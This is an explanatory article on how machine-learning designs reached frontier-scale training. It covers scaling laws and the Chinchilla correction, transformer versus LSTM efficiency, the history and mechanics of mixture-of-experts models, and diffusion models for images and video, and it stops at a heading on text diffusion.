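In early 2020, researchers still disagreed about whether larger models were worth the money. Turing-NLG was twice the size of Megatron-LM but scored only 1.5 percentage points higher on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage. Brown and colleagues quote critics who concluded from this that adding far more hardware and data was the wrong path. A few months later, GPT-3 scored 76% on the test without examples in the prompt and 86% with them, up from a previous best of 68%.

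OpenAI had a reason to expect the improvement. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had trained transformers of up to 1.5 billion parameters and measured the loss, the average error in predicting the next token. It fell as a power of the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D and the compute C. With compute divided in the best way between size and data, the relation was

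L ∝ C^(−0.05)

so ten times the compute cut the loss by about 11%. That is a small return, but it held over about eight orders of magnitude, and GPT-3 followed the trend closely for two more. The GPT-3 paper's list of contributions credits Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish with the first prediction that a giant language model would keep improving.

The scaling laws probably led to GPT-3 sooner, but labs could spend nearly as much on training without them. Google had already trained T5 and Meena when Kaplan and colleagues published the laws. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), the T5 paper, reports a smaller set of comparisons, in which a larger model trained for fewer steps often beat a smaller one trained on more data.

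Kaplan and colleagues recommended using extra compute mostly to enlarge the model, with parameters growing in proportion to C^0.73 and training tokens in proportion to C^0.27, where C is training compute. Ten times the compute would then mean about 5.4 times the parameters but only 1.9 times the tokens. OpenAI followed this advice with GPT-3, which trained on 1.7 tokens per parameter, compared with about 90 for T5.

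Two years later, DeepMind's *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) showed that the advice was wrong. The team trained over 400 models and found that parameters and tokens should grow equally, each in proportion to about C^0.5. They attributed the earlier error mainly to the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the parameters, which researchers usually lower towards the end of training. Kaplan's team had used one long schedule for every model and estimated the results of shorter runs from the loss partway through. A model stopped partway does worse than one whose schedule ends at that point, so short training looked less effective than it was. Many of the earlier models were also very small.

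As a test, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It clearly beat the company's Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and used the same amount of compute. Other researchers have since confirmed that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, according to *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues.

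The mistake didn't cost GPT-3 much. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where E is the error that no model can avoid, and A, B, α and β are constants. Putting GPT-3's size and data into it gives a loss that a well-balanced model would have reached with about a third of the compute. OpenAI could have got the same result from a cheaper run, which might have made it happen some months earlier.

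### Was compute the bottleneck?

Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero used more than 10^23 FLOP in 2017, the same order of magnitude as GPT-3. Google's parent company, Alphabet, owned both DeepMind and the lab that invented the transformer, so it had both the architecture and access to that much compute in 2017. It still didn't combine them until Meena in January 2020. This is good evidence that the supply of compute did not determine the length of the lag, at least for the richest companies.

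AlphaGo Zero's compute doesn't mean that Alphabet could have trained GPT-3 in 2017. Most of that compute went on having the system play games against itself, and for that each chip can run its own copy of a fairly small network with little need to communicate. DeepMind reported that AlphaZero, the successor it announced that December, used 5,000 of Google's first-generation AI chips to play the games and 64 second-generation chips to train the network. First-generation chips could run a trained network but not train one. GPT-3 needed thousands of chips that could all train, with fast links between them and software to spread one model across them. Epoch AI's figure is an estimate, but an error of a factor of two or three wouldn't change the argument.

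Megatron-LM sustained about 15 petaFLOP per second (15 × 10^15 operations) on 512 V100s. At that speed, training GPT-3 would have taken eight months, and eight times as many chips could have done it in one. Summit, a US government supercomputer, had more than 27,000 V100s in June 2018. So a machine big enough for GPT-3 existed a year after the transformer paper, but it belonged to a national laboratory and ran scientific simulations.

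Compute limited OpenAI, which had far less money than Google. Microsoft announced a billion-dollar investment in OpenAI in July 2019, five months after GPT-2, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on part of a cluster that Microsoft provided. The timing suggests that GPT-2's results helped attract the investment.

### How far ahead of the LSTM was it?

Labs might have scaled up the transformer sooner if small experiments had shown how large its lead would become. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested whether that lead depends on scale. They measured it by compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a better design cuts the compute needed to reach the same loss. The numbers below come from the latest version of the paper, whose figures differ from those in earlier versions.

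The team, mostly at MIT, trained LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and transformers of 1.6 to 29 million on the same web text, tuning the learning rate separately for each design. They subtracted an unavoidable loss of 1.9 from every result and fitted a power law to the best loss at each level of compute, C. The transformer's remaining loss fell as C^(−0.093) and the LSTM's as C^(−0.067). A transformer built from 2017-era parts had almost the same exponent as the modern one, −0.089, so the difference in slope comes from the architecture, not later refinements.

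The gap widens with scale because the slopes differ. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a loss of 3.4 above the unavoidable level, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. At 2017 compute levels, the fitted curves give a gap of about 77 times. The two exponents imply that the gap grows in proportion to C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's compute, so it nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in C.

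Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, switching from an LSTM to a 2017-style transformer with Kaplan's balance of size and data cuts the compute needed by a factor of 352. Correcting the balance adds a factor of 3.7, and all the other improvements they counted bring the total to 3,360. Anson Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated a factor of 22,000 for 2012 to 2023, based on published models.

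The large figures are much less certain than the small ones. By the six-operations rule, the biggest runs used about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, so the 2023 figure lies more than 10,000 times beyond the data. Even the factor of 77 is an extrapolation. When the team made the difference between the two exponents 25% larger or smaller, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860 if the curves still had to match the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP, and from 17 to 2.16 million if they did not. The first range is fairer because the second also changes the predictions at scales where loss was measured.

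The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues accept that better settings could narrow the gap. They passed the error signal back through only 32 steps, which makes it harder for an LSTM to learn links across longer distances.

However, every text in the experiments was only 128 tokens long, which probably favoured the LSTM. With texts of 1,024 tokens, Kaplan and colleagues had found that LSTMs did as well as transformers on tokens near the start but fell behind on later ones. The direction of the result therefore seems sound, and an earlier comparison on speech shows the same pattern. The size of the gap at GPT-3's scale is still a guess, since nobody has published an LSTM language model trained with nearly that much compute.

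## Why did mixture-of-experts take until the 2020s to become standard?

In January 2017, five months before the transformer paper, Google researchers built language models with up to 137 billion parameters by putting mixture-of-experts (MoE) layers between LSTM layers. An MoE layer replaces one feed-forward layer with many parallel ones, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Google's GLaM, the first published MoE model trained with more compute than GPT-3, came out in December 2021, 59 months after the LSTM models. Most leading labs that publish their designs had switched to MoE by 2025.

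Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton proposed mixtures of experts in 1991. Several small networks each learned part of a problem, and a gating network learned how much weight to give each one's answer. Every expert processed every training example, so each added expert made the model slower. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini et al., 2017) introduced a gate that gives most experts a weight of exactly zero, so the chips don't have to run them. The lag is more fairly counted from 2017 than from 1991, which would make it thirty years, because labs use the design today to save compute.

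### How a token reaches its experts

The gate, now usually called the router, is a small table of parameters W. For a token represented by the list of numbers x, the layer works as follows:

- Scores: h = W x, one score for each of the N experts.
- Weights: p = softmax(h), the same function that attention uses.
- Choice: keep the k experts with the highest weights and skip the rest.
- Output: y = Σ pᵢ Eᵢ(x), summed over the chosen experts, where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i.

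Suppose a layer has four experts, and a token's scores are 2, 1, 0 and −1. Softmax turns these into weights of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. With k = 2, only the first two experts run. Some versions rescale those two weights to add up to 1, so the output is 0.73 times the first expert's result plus 0.27 times the second's. The next token may go to a different pair. The error signal reaches the router through the weights of the chosen experts, so the router trains along with the rest of the network.

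An MoE model has both a total parameter count and an active parameter count, which is the number it uses for one token. *GLaM* (Du, Huang et al., 2021) describes a transformer with 64 layers, half of which have 64 experts each, with two active per token. Each expert multiplies by two tables of 8,192 × 32,768 numbers in turn, so it has about 537 million parameters.

- All experts: 32 layers × 64 experts × 537 million ≈ 1.1 trillion.
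- Active experts: 32 layers × 2 experts × 537 million ≈ 34 billion.
- Everything else, which every token uses: about 62 billion.

GLaM has about 1.2 trillion parameters, of which about 97 billion (8%) are active for each token. Training compute depends on the active parameters. At six operations per active parameter per token, training on 600 billion tokens took 6 × 97 billion × 600 billion ≈ 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly more than GPT-3. Two dense models from the same few months, DeepMind's Gopher and the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing, used more. GLaM was probably in the top ten by compute at its release, but it's less clear that it was in the top five.

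| Model | Released | Total parameters | Active parameters | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GShard | June 2020 | 600 billion | 1.5 billion | 0.25% |
| Switch-C | January 2021 | 1.6 trillion | 1.5 billion | 0.1% |
| GLaM | December 2021 | 1.2 trillion | 97 billion | 8% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | December 2023 | 47 billion | 13 billion | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
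| Qwen3 | April 2025 | 235 billion | 22 billion | 9% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |

GShard and Switch-C had more parameters than GPT-3 but did about as much arithmetic per token as GPT-2, so neither was a frontier-scale training run. Their active parameter counts come from Du and colleagues.

### Expert collapse

Without a correction, a router tends to send most tokens to the same few experts. Those experts then get more training, so the router sends them even more tokens. In one of Shazeer and colleagues' experiments with 256 experts, the busiest expert received 17.8 times the average load. Adding two penalties for imbalance to the training loss cut this to 1.14 times, and perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) fell from 39.8 to 35.6.

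Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, simplified the penalties to a single term:

balance loss = α × N × Σ fᵢ Pᵢ

Here fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i, Pᵢ is the average weight the router gives that expert, and α is a small constant, 0.01 in their models. With four experts and a perfectly even spread, N × Σ fᵢ Pᵢ is 4 × 4 × (¼ × ¼) = 1. If one expert takes every token with full weight, the result is 4. Each expert also has a fixed capacity, slightly above an even share of the tokens. Tokens over the limit skip the layer unchanged, which typically happened to fewer than 1% of them.

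The penalty can send tokens to worse experts because it pushes them towards idle ones. DeepSeek-V3 mostly avoids this by adding a small number to each expert's score. The number goes up when the expert gets too few tokens and down when it gets too many, and it affects which experts the router picks but not how much weight their outputs get. Kimi K3 sets the allocation directly from the distribution of router scores, which removes one more setting to tune.

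Researchers had a good enough remedy for collapse in 2017, so it explains little of the delay after that.

### Communication between chips

A large MoE model spreads its experts over many chips, so tokens have to travel to their experts and back in every MoE layer. Shazeer and colleagues pointed out that this communication is practical only if each expert does a lot of arithmetic for every number it receives. For an expert with one hidden layer, the ratio of arithmetic to numbers received equals the size of that layer, and they used experts with thousands of hidden units. Chips also work efficiently only on large batches, and splitting a batch among thousands of experts leaves each with very few tokens, so they combined the tokens from all the chips before sending them to the experts.

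This worked well on small clusters. On a standard test of predicting words in news text, an MoE model matched the best published LSTM with 6% of the arithmetic per word. An MoE model that used about as much arithmetic as the LSTM reached a perplexity of 28.0, compared with 34.7 for the LSTM after the same number of passes over the data. In a larger experiment on 100 billion words, results improved as the number of experts grew to 65,536, then got worse at 131,072.

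Anyone who wanted to repeat this with a transformer had to hand-write the code that moved tokens between chips. Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues (2020) automated most of that work in *GShard*. A researcher writes the model as if for one huge chip and marks how to divide a few of its tables, and the compiler generates the communication. The team used GShard to train a 600-billion-parameter transformer that translates 100 languages into English. Training took four days on 2,048 cores of Google's AI chips, or 22 core-years, and the model scored 44.3 on BLEU. The best dense model they compared it with took about 235 core-years and scored 36.9. That model was 96 layers deep and was split across chips layer by layer, which may account for some of the difference in compute.

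Fedus and colleagues then cut communication by sending each token to only one expert. Shazeer had thought in 2017 that a router could learn only by comparing at least two. Using one expert worked slightly better for a given amount of training time, but later models went back to using more. Mixtral sends each token to two experts, DeepSeek-V3 to eight and Kimi K3 to sixteen. Other ways of hiding the communication delay have lasted longer. DeepSeek and some other labs add a shared expert that processes every token, and *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes how Nvidia's training software runs this expert while the tokens are in transit.

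### Unstable training and weak fine-tuning

Chips train faster with 16-bit numbers than with 32-bit ones, but MoE models often failed at the lower precision. Lepikhin and colleagues used 32-bit numbers throughout for their main models. They also tried a trillion-parameter model in 16-bit but left out its results because of numerical problems. Fedus and colleagues found that only the router's calculation needed 32 bits. In their test with 32 experts, pure 16-bit training diverged, while 16-bit training with a 32-bit router was as accurate as full 32-bit training and 20% faster. Starting from smaller random parameters also made early training much more predictable.

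These fixes weren't enough for every bigger model. Switch-C, with 1.6 trillion parameters, trained smoothly. Switch-XXL had a quarter as many parameters but did about ten times as much arithmetic per token, and it was sometimes unstable, so the team stopped training it early. Instability therefore seems to have grown more with the number of parameters used per token than with the total, which is a problem for frontier runs, where many parameters are used per token. GLaM's team got past this with routine precautions, skipping updates that contained invalid numbers and restarting from an earlier saved copy when the loss jumped.

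The other weakness of mixture-of-experts models was fine-tuning. In 2021 labs still judged language models mostly by training them further on small labelled datasets, which a model with many times more parameters overfits more easily. Fedus and colleagues raised dropout to 40% inside the experts and kept it at 10% elsewhere, which helped slightly. Switch-XXL still scored 87.5 on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, against 89.3 for the dense T5, although it was better at predicting text after training on about half as much of it. Du and colleagues avoided the problem with GLaM by testing it with examples in the prompt, as GPT-3 had been tested. GLaM beat GPT-3 on average across 29 tests, with about half the arithmetic per token.

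### Why the best-known models stayed dense

By the end of 2021 Google had shown with GLaM that MoE worked at roughly GPT-3's scale. Four months later it announced PaLM, a dense transformer with 540 billion parameters and about seven times GLaM's training compute. Google had more experience with MoE than any other lab and still chose a dense design for its largest run.

Fedus and colleagues had already argued that dense models kept improving as they grew, which left little reason to try anything riskier, and that existing chips and software suited them. Sparse models were also complicated, hard to train and slowed by communication between chips. Small experiments may have understated the design's benefits too. Du and colleagues found that MoE and dense models with similar arithmetic per token did about equally well at small sizes, but that MoE models did better at larger ones. This doesn't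 entirely match the results of Fedus and colleagues, also at Google, who measured gains with as few as two experts.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains that Meta chose a dense transformer over an MoE model to maximise training stability. A new failure in a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B's would be expensive. Other labs were already releasing MoE models by then, and caution probably delayed Meta by one generation. It switched to MoE nine months later with Llama 4, as *Evolution of meta's llama models and parameter-efficient fine-tuning of large language models* (2025) describes.

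OpenAI may have switched much earlier. In July 2023 the newsletter SemiAnalysis reported that GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion parameters divided among 16 experts, with two active for each token. OpenAI has never confirmed this, and its GPT-4 technical report did not disclose the architecture. If the SemiAnalysis report is right, GPT-4 was the first MoE model at the top of the compute ranking, 74 months after Shazeer and colleagues' paper, and secrecy made dense models seem more dominant from 2022 to 2024 than they were.

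The same problem affects later models. *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2025) lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet as an MoE model but gives no evidence for this, and Anthropic has not published the model's design.

### Mixtral and DeepSeek-V3

The French company Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B for anyone to download in December 2023. It matched or beat Meta's Llama 2 70B on most tests with less than a fifth of the active parameters. In February 2024 Google disclosed that Gemini 1.5 Pro was an MoE model, confirming that the design worked in a leading commercial system. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, released DeepSeek-V3, also an MoE model, in December 2024.

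By September 2026, Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* listed MoE models including Kimi K2 with 1 trillion parameters, DeepSeek V4-Pro with 1.6 trillion and Kimi K3 with 2.8 trillion. Smaller developers use the design too. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model with 519 billion parameters, 33 billion of them active, planned around 75 days of training on 1,024 Nvidia H200 chips. Its successor, described in the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), has 688 billion parameters. The team raised the number of experts per layer from 192 to 256 but kept 33 billion parameters active, so the larger model needs almost no extra arithmetic per token.

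DeepSeek-V3 is the usual evidence for how much compute MoE saves. According to Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, its final training run took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, while Llama 3.1 405B took about 30.84 million hours on H100 chips, about 11 times as many.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 405 billion | 10.9 |
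| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15.6 trillion | 1.05 |
| Training compute (six-operations rule) | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 11.5 |
| GPU-hours | 2.788 million | 30.84 million | 11.1 |

Nearly all of the saving in GPU-hours comes from using fewer parameters per token. The two runs processed almost the same number of tokens and got about the same number of operations from each GPU-hour. That is a little surprising, because DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which these chips process about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Communication between chips may have offset this advantage, since the H800, a version of the H100 made for export to China, has slower links.

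The comparison doesn't show that MoE makes training 11 times more efficient, because the models differ in other ways that affect quality. DeepSeek-V3 came out five months later and trained on different data. It also used a more compact form of attention and an extra training task, predicting several tokens ahead. Meta could have trained a smaller dense model, and nobody knows how far behind it would have been.

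Controlled experiments show smaller speedups. Fedus and colleagues' small model, with 64 experts, matched the quality of a dense model that used the same arithmetic per token in a seventh of the training time. It matched a larger dense model 2.5 times as fast. Switch-C reached a given quality four times as fast as the 11-billion-parameter T5. The dense models in the first two comparisons had under a billion parameters, so it is uncertain how well the speedups carry over to a frontier run. Training GLaM took about a third of the energy used to train GPT-3, but Du and colleagues attribute part of the saving to newer chips and better software.

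### Memory, bandwidth and LatentMoE

An MoE model saves arithmetic but not memory. Any token may need any expert, so all of them must be in memory when the model answers users. Kimi K3's parameters take up about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each, enough to fill 70 chips with 80 GB of memory. Du and colleagues noted in 2021 that this makes an MoE model expensive to run when it has few users. Sharing the cost among many users became much easier after ChatGPT, which probably helped the design spread. A lab can also distill the model into a small dense one, but Fedus and colleagues kept only about 30% of the quality gain that way.

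*LatentMoE* (Elango, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) calculates what limits the speed of Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on Nvidia's GB200 chips. Each chip can do 1,250 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory, so an expert needs a batch of at least 1,418 tokens to keep the chip busy. When users want fast replies, batches are small and an expert typically gets a few hundred tokens, so the chip spends most of its time loading parameters. With larger batches, sending tokens between chips takes about nine times as long as the arithmetic.

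Both costs grow with the width of a token's representation, the length of its list of numbers. LatentMoE, which Elango and colleagues developed at Nvidia, shortens the list before sending it:

- One table of parameters compresses each token, for instance from 4,096 numbers to 1,024.
- The token travels to its experts and back in compressed form, and the experts work on that form too.
- A second table expands the combined result to 4,096 numbers again.

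The router still reads the uncompressed tokens, so compression doesn't affect the choice of experts. Compressing tokens fourfold cuts both the traffic and the parameters loaded per expert by the same factor. This makes room for four times as many experts in total and about four times as many active ones. In a test model with 95 billion parameters, the design raised the score on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, from 59.0 to 62.2 with the same number of active parameters. Compressing more than fourfold hurt quality.

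On two H100 chips, a LatentMoE model generated text 12% more slowly than the standard design when serving one request at a time, and at most 6% more slowly when serving many. Nvidia uses LatentMoE in its larger Nemotron 3 models. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) compares a standard layer that uses 6 of 128 experts with a LatentMoE layer that uses 22 of 512.

Kimi K3, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, uses the same idea with 16 of 896 experts active in each layer, compared with 8 of 384 in its predecessor, Kimi K2. Wallstreetcn's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, a Chinese analysis of K3's training, explains why doubling the number of active experts did not double the traffic per layer. K2 sent each token to 8 experts as a list of 7,168 numbers, or 57,344 in all. K3 sends a list of 3,584 numbers to 16 experts, for the same total. Traffic per token still rose by around half because K3 has 92 MoE layers, while K2 had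 about 60.

Kimi (2026) puts the overall gain in scaling efficiency over K2 at about 2.5 times, but that figure also covers new attention layers, a deeper network and better data, and Moonshot has not published the GPU-hours. Communication remains the main bottleneck in running such a model. *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026) simulated K3 on 192 combinations of server layout and network settings, and moving data took 89.4% of the average inference time. Moonshot recommends running K3 on groups of at least 64 chips with fast links between them, hardware that few organisations had when Shazeer and colleagues wrote their paper.

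## Did diffusion models ever reach the largest training runs?

In March 2015, researchers at Stanford and Berkeley published a method, now called diffusion, for generating data such as images by starting from noise and removing it step by step. Diffusion became the dominant method for image generation in 2022 and for video generation soon after. The first diffusion training run to rank among the world's ten largest may have been the one for Sora, a video generator that OpenAI announced in February 2024, but OpenAI has never published Sora's training compute. No image diffusion model has come close to frontier-scale training, and neither has any text diffusion model whose training compute is known.

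Diffusion is a way of training a network and generating with it, not an architecture. It works with any network that takes in noisy data and returns an output of the same size. The 2015 paper on the method used small feed-forward networks, the image generators of 2022 used mostly convolutional layers, and most large diffusion models now use transformers. The lags below are counted from the 2015 paper.

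### Adding noise and removing it

Training starts with a real picture x₀, whose pixel values lie between −1 and 1. The forward process adds a little random noise, then a little more, for T steps, until almost nothing of the picture is left. Many small doses of noise add up to one larger dose, so the training program can jump straight to any step t:

x_t = √ᾱ_t x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε

Here ε is a list of random numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and ᾱ_t is the product (1 − β₁)(1 − β₂)…(1 − β_t), where each β sets how much noise one step adds. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) used 1,000 steps and increased β from 0.0001 to 0.02. Halfway through, each pixel is 0.28 times its original value plus 0.96 times the noise. At the last step, the original value is multiplied by 0.006.

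The network receives the noisy picture and the step number t, and its task is to output the noise. Training minimises the simplified loss

L_simple = E ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²

where ε_θ is the network's output and E is the average over training pictures, random steps and random noise. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.5 and the noise drawn for it at step 500 is −1.2. The network receives 0.28 × 0.5 − 0.96 × 1.2 ≈ −1.01. If it outputs −1.1, the squared error for that pixel is 0.01. It can do better than guessing because it receives all the other pixels too, and pictures have regularities that noise lacks.

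Generation runs the steps backwards. It begins with pure noise and computes, for each t from T down to 1,

x_{t−1} = (x_t − β_t / √(1 − ᾱ_t) × ε_θ(x_t, t)) / √(1 − β_t) + σ_t z

Each sampling step subtracts a small part of the predicted noise, rescales the result, and adds a little fresh noise z of size σ_t (none at the last step). Training needs one pass through the network per picture, at one random step, while generating a picture takes 1,000 passes, run one after another.

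### The quiet years

Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues borrowed the idea for diffusion models from statistical physics in *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (2015). They tested it on a two-dimensional spiral of points, handwritten digits, tiny colour photographs, and textures of bark and dead leaves. The experiments showed that the mathematics worked, but the pictures were not impressive. Five years later, Ho and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet shown diffusion models generating high-quality samples.

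Meanwhile, most researchers who wanted realistic pictures used generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. A GAN trains one network to make pictures and a second to tell them from real ones. GANs were hard to train, but they generated a picture in a single pass through the network, and by 2018 the best ones made convincing fake photographs.

Interest in noise-based methods revived in 2019. In *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution*, Song and Ermon trained one network to estimate, at many noise levels, the direction in which a noisy picture becomes more probable. This turned out to be almost the same task as predicting the noise. Picture quality is usually measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares statistics of generated and real pictures, and lower is better. On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs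 32 pixels wide, Song and Ermon's FID was 25.3, not far behind the 21.7 of a GAN from 2018. A year later Ho and colleagues reached 3.17, slightly better than the 3.26 of the best GAN they listed that also didn't use labels.

Nearly half of the improvement on Song and Ermon's score came from a change to the loss. The loss derived from the 2015 mathematics gives a lot of weight to steps with very little noise, which are easy and affect details that people can hardly see. Dropping those weights gives the simplified loss above, which lowered the FID of Ho and colleagues' network from 13.5 to 3.17.

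Compute doesn't explain the wait between the first diffusion paper in 2015 and Ho and colleagues' model. Epoch AI estimates that their model for generating bedroom pictures took 7.8 × 10^19 FLOP to train, and Google had already used about 10^20 FLOP to train Inception v3, an image classifier, in December 2015. Ho and colleagues used a U-Net, a network that shrinks a picture through convolutional layers and enlarges it again, with direct links between layers of the same resolution. The U-Net came out two months after the first diffusion paper. Ho and colleagues also added some attention and a normalisation method from 2018, so nobody could have built exactly their model in 2015. But somebody could probably have got much closer than anyone did if more than a few people had been working on it.

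Slow generation was the more lasting problem. *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2020) reported that, on one Nvidia 2080 Ti graphics card, a diffusion model took about 20 hours to make 50,000 images 32 pixels wide, while a GAN took less than a minute. At 256 pixels, the diffusion model would have needed nearly 1,000 hours, or 72 seconds per image. The paper also introduced a faster method that needs no retraining. It adds no fresh noise at each step, which makes the path from noise to image fixed, so the program can take larger steps along it. This made generation 10 to 100 times faster with a small loss of quality. A few months later, *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2021) also trained the network to choose the size of the fresh noise, which was another way to generate images in fewer steps.

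### Overtaking GANs

Diffusion models still trailed GANs on ImageNet, whose pictures are larger and more varied than CIFAR-10's. In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (May 2021), Dhariwal and Nichol suggested that this was because researchers had spent years refining the networks inside GANs, and because GANs could trade some variety for realism.

Dhariwal and Nichol, both at OpenAI, first improved the U-Net by testing changes such as more attention heads and attention at three resolutions instead of one. On ImageNet pictures 256 pixels wide, their FID was still 10.94, worse than the 6.95 of BigGAN-deep, the leading GAN. They then trained a separate classifier on noisy pictures. At each generation step, it estimates the probability of the wanted label, and the program nudges the picture to raise that probability. This guidance lowered the FID to 4.59. Making the guidance ten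 times stronger produced more realistic but less varied pictures, and the FID rose to 9.11.

The guided model also beat BigGAN-deep with only 25 steps, with an FID of 5.44. It covered more of the variety in the real photographs, with a recall of 0.52 against BigGAN-deep's 0.28. This was diffusion's first convincing result at scale, six years and two months after the first diffusion paper.

Products followed within a year. OpenAI's first DALL-E, from January 2021, used a transformer to generate pictures token by token, but DALL-E 2, from April 2022, used diffusion. Google's Imagen followed in May and Stable Diffusion in August. Anyone could download Stable Diffusion, and it could run on a good home graphics card because its diffusion steps work on a compressed version of the picture. A separate network compresses a 512-by-512-pixel picture from 786,432 numbers to 16,384.

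### The diffusion transformer

The 2022 image generators predicted noise with U-Nets. In December 2022 William Peebles and Saining Xie published the diffusion transformer, which replaces the U-Net with a transformer and keeps the rest of the method. It cuts the compressed picture into small patches, as the vision transformer does, and treats each patch as a token. A picture of 256 by 256 pixels becomes 256 tokens.

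Peebles and Xie trained twelve models, combining four network sizes with three patch sizes. Networks that did more arithmetic in one pass generally made better pictures, with a correlation of −0.93 between arithmetic and FID, an image-quality score where lower is better. Smaller patches helped about as much as a larger network if they added the same amount of arithmetic. Their largest model reached an FID of 2.27 on ImageNet, compared with 3.60 for the best earlier diffusion model.

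Twelve small models trained on 1.3 million pictures are weak evidence about training runs thousands of times larger. Still, they gave labs a reason to expect that more compute would keep improving results, much as Kaplan and colleagues' scaling laws had done for language models. Because the models were transformers, image and video teams could also use the chips and software already tuned for language models. Peebles went on to co-lead the work on Sora, which OpenAI described as a diffusion transformer. Stability AI switched to transformers with Stable Diffusion 3 at about the same time, and Meta closely based the network for its video generator, Movie Gen, on its Llama 3 language model.

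In 2021, transformers and diffusion were competing approaches to image generation. DALL-E used a transformer, while Dhariwal and Nichol used diffusion with a U-Net. By 2024 the two approaches had merged, with a transformer replacing the U-Net and diffusion remaining the training method.

### Image and video runs against language runs

The table compares the training compute of diffusion models, where an estimate exists, with that of a leading language model from the same year. Most figures come from Epoch AI. For Stable Diffusion, Stability AI reported about 150,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips. Each chip can do at most 3.1 × 10^14 operations a second, so the run can't have used more than 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP. At a third of that speed, which is more typical, it would have used about 6 × 10^22 FLOP.

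| Year | Diffusion model | Training compute (FLOP) | Language model | Training compute (FLOP) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Ho and colleagues' bedrooms | 7.8 × 10^19 | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 | about 4,000 |
| 2022 | Stable Diffusion | at most 1.7 × 10^23 | GPT-3.5 | 2.6 × 10^24 | at least 15 |
| 2024 | Stable Diffusion 3 | under 10^23 | Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | more than 380 |
| 2024 | Movie Gen Video | 1.6 × 10^24 | Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | about 24 |

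Image diffusion models never reached the scale of the largest training runs. They came closest to language models in 2022, then fell behind again because language runs grew and image runs hardly did. Stability AI put the cost of Stable Diffusion at about $600,000, and a run that cheap was enough to change the field. The next improvements came from better captions, better networks and more careful data selection, so developers had little reason to spend a hundred times more.

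Image generation did reach frontier scale, but with a different kind of model. In March 2025 OpenAI replaced DALL-E in ChatGPT with an image generator built into GPT-4o, which Epoch AI estimates was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. OpenAI described the generator as autoregressive, meaning that it produces an image piece by piece in order, as a language model produces text.

It is less clear whether video models reached this scale. A clip contains many frames, so video models have far more data to train on and need far more compute per example. Epoch AI lists OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3 as probably above 10^25 FLOP, but marks all three as speculative. It reasons that viewers preferred their clips to those from Meta's Movie Gen, which used slightly under 10^25 FLOP, and that OpenAI and Google had more chips than Meta had used.

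The figure for Movie Gen is the weakest part of the estimate, because Epoch AI's own table of models gives 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. If the table is right, Sora could have used several times Movie Gen's compute and still have been well under 10^25. Better clips may also come from better data or a better design, and benchmark scores are a poor guide to a language model's compute for the same reason.

If Sora was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, it was a frontier run under the top-ten rule. When OpenAI announced it in February 2024, only six models on Epoch AI's list were at or above that level, so Sora would have ranked seventh or higher, though it may have missed the top five. The lag would then be 107 months from the 2015 paper, or 44 from Ho and colleagues' paper. By December 2024, when Veo 2 came out, ten language models had already used at least 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so Veo 2 would have needed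 more than that to make the top ten. Diffusion probably reached the edge of the frontier once, in video, but this can't be confirmed without a figure from OpenAI.

### Diffusion for text

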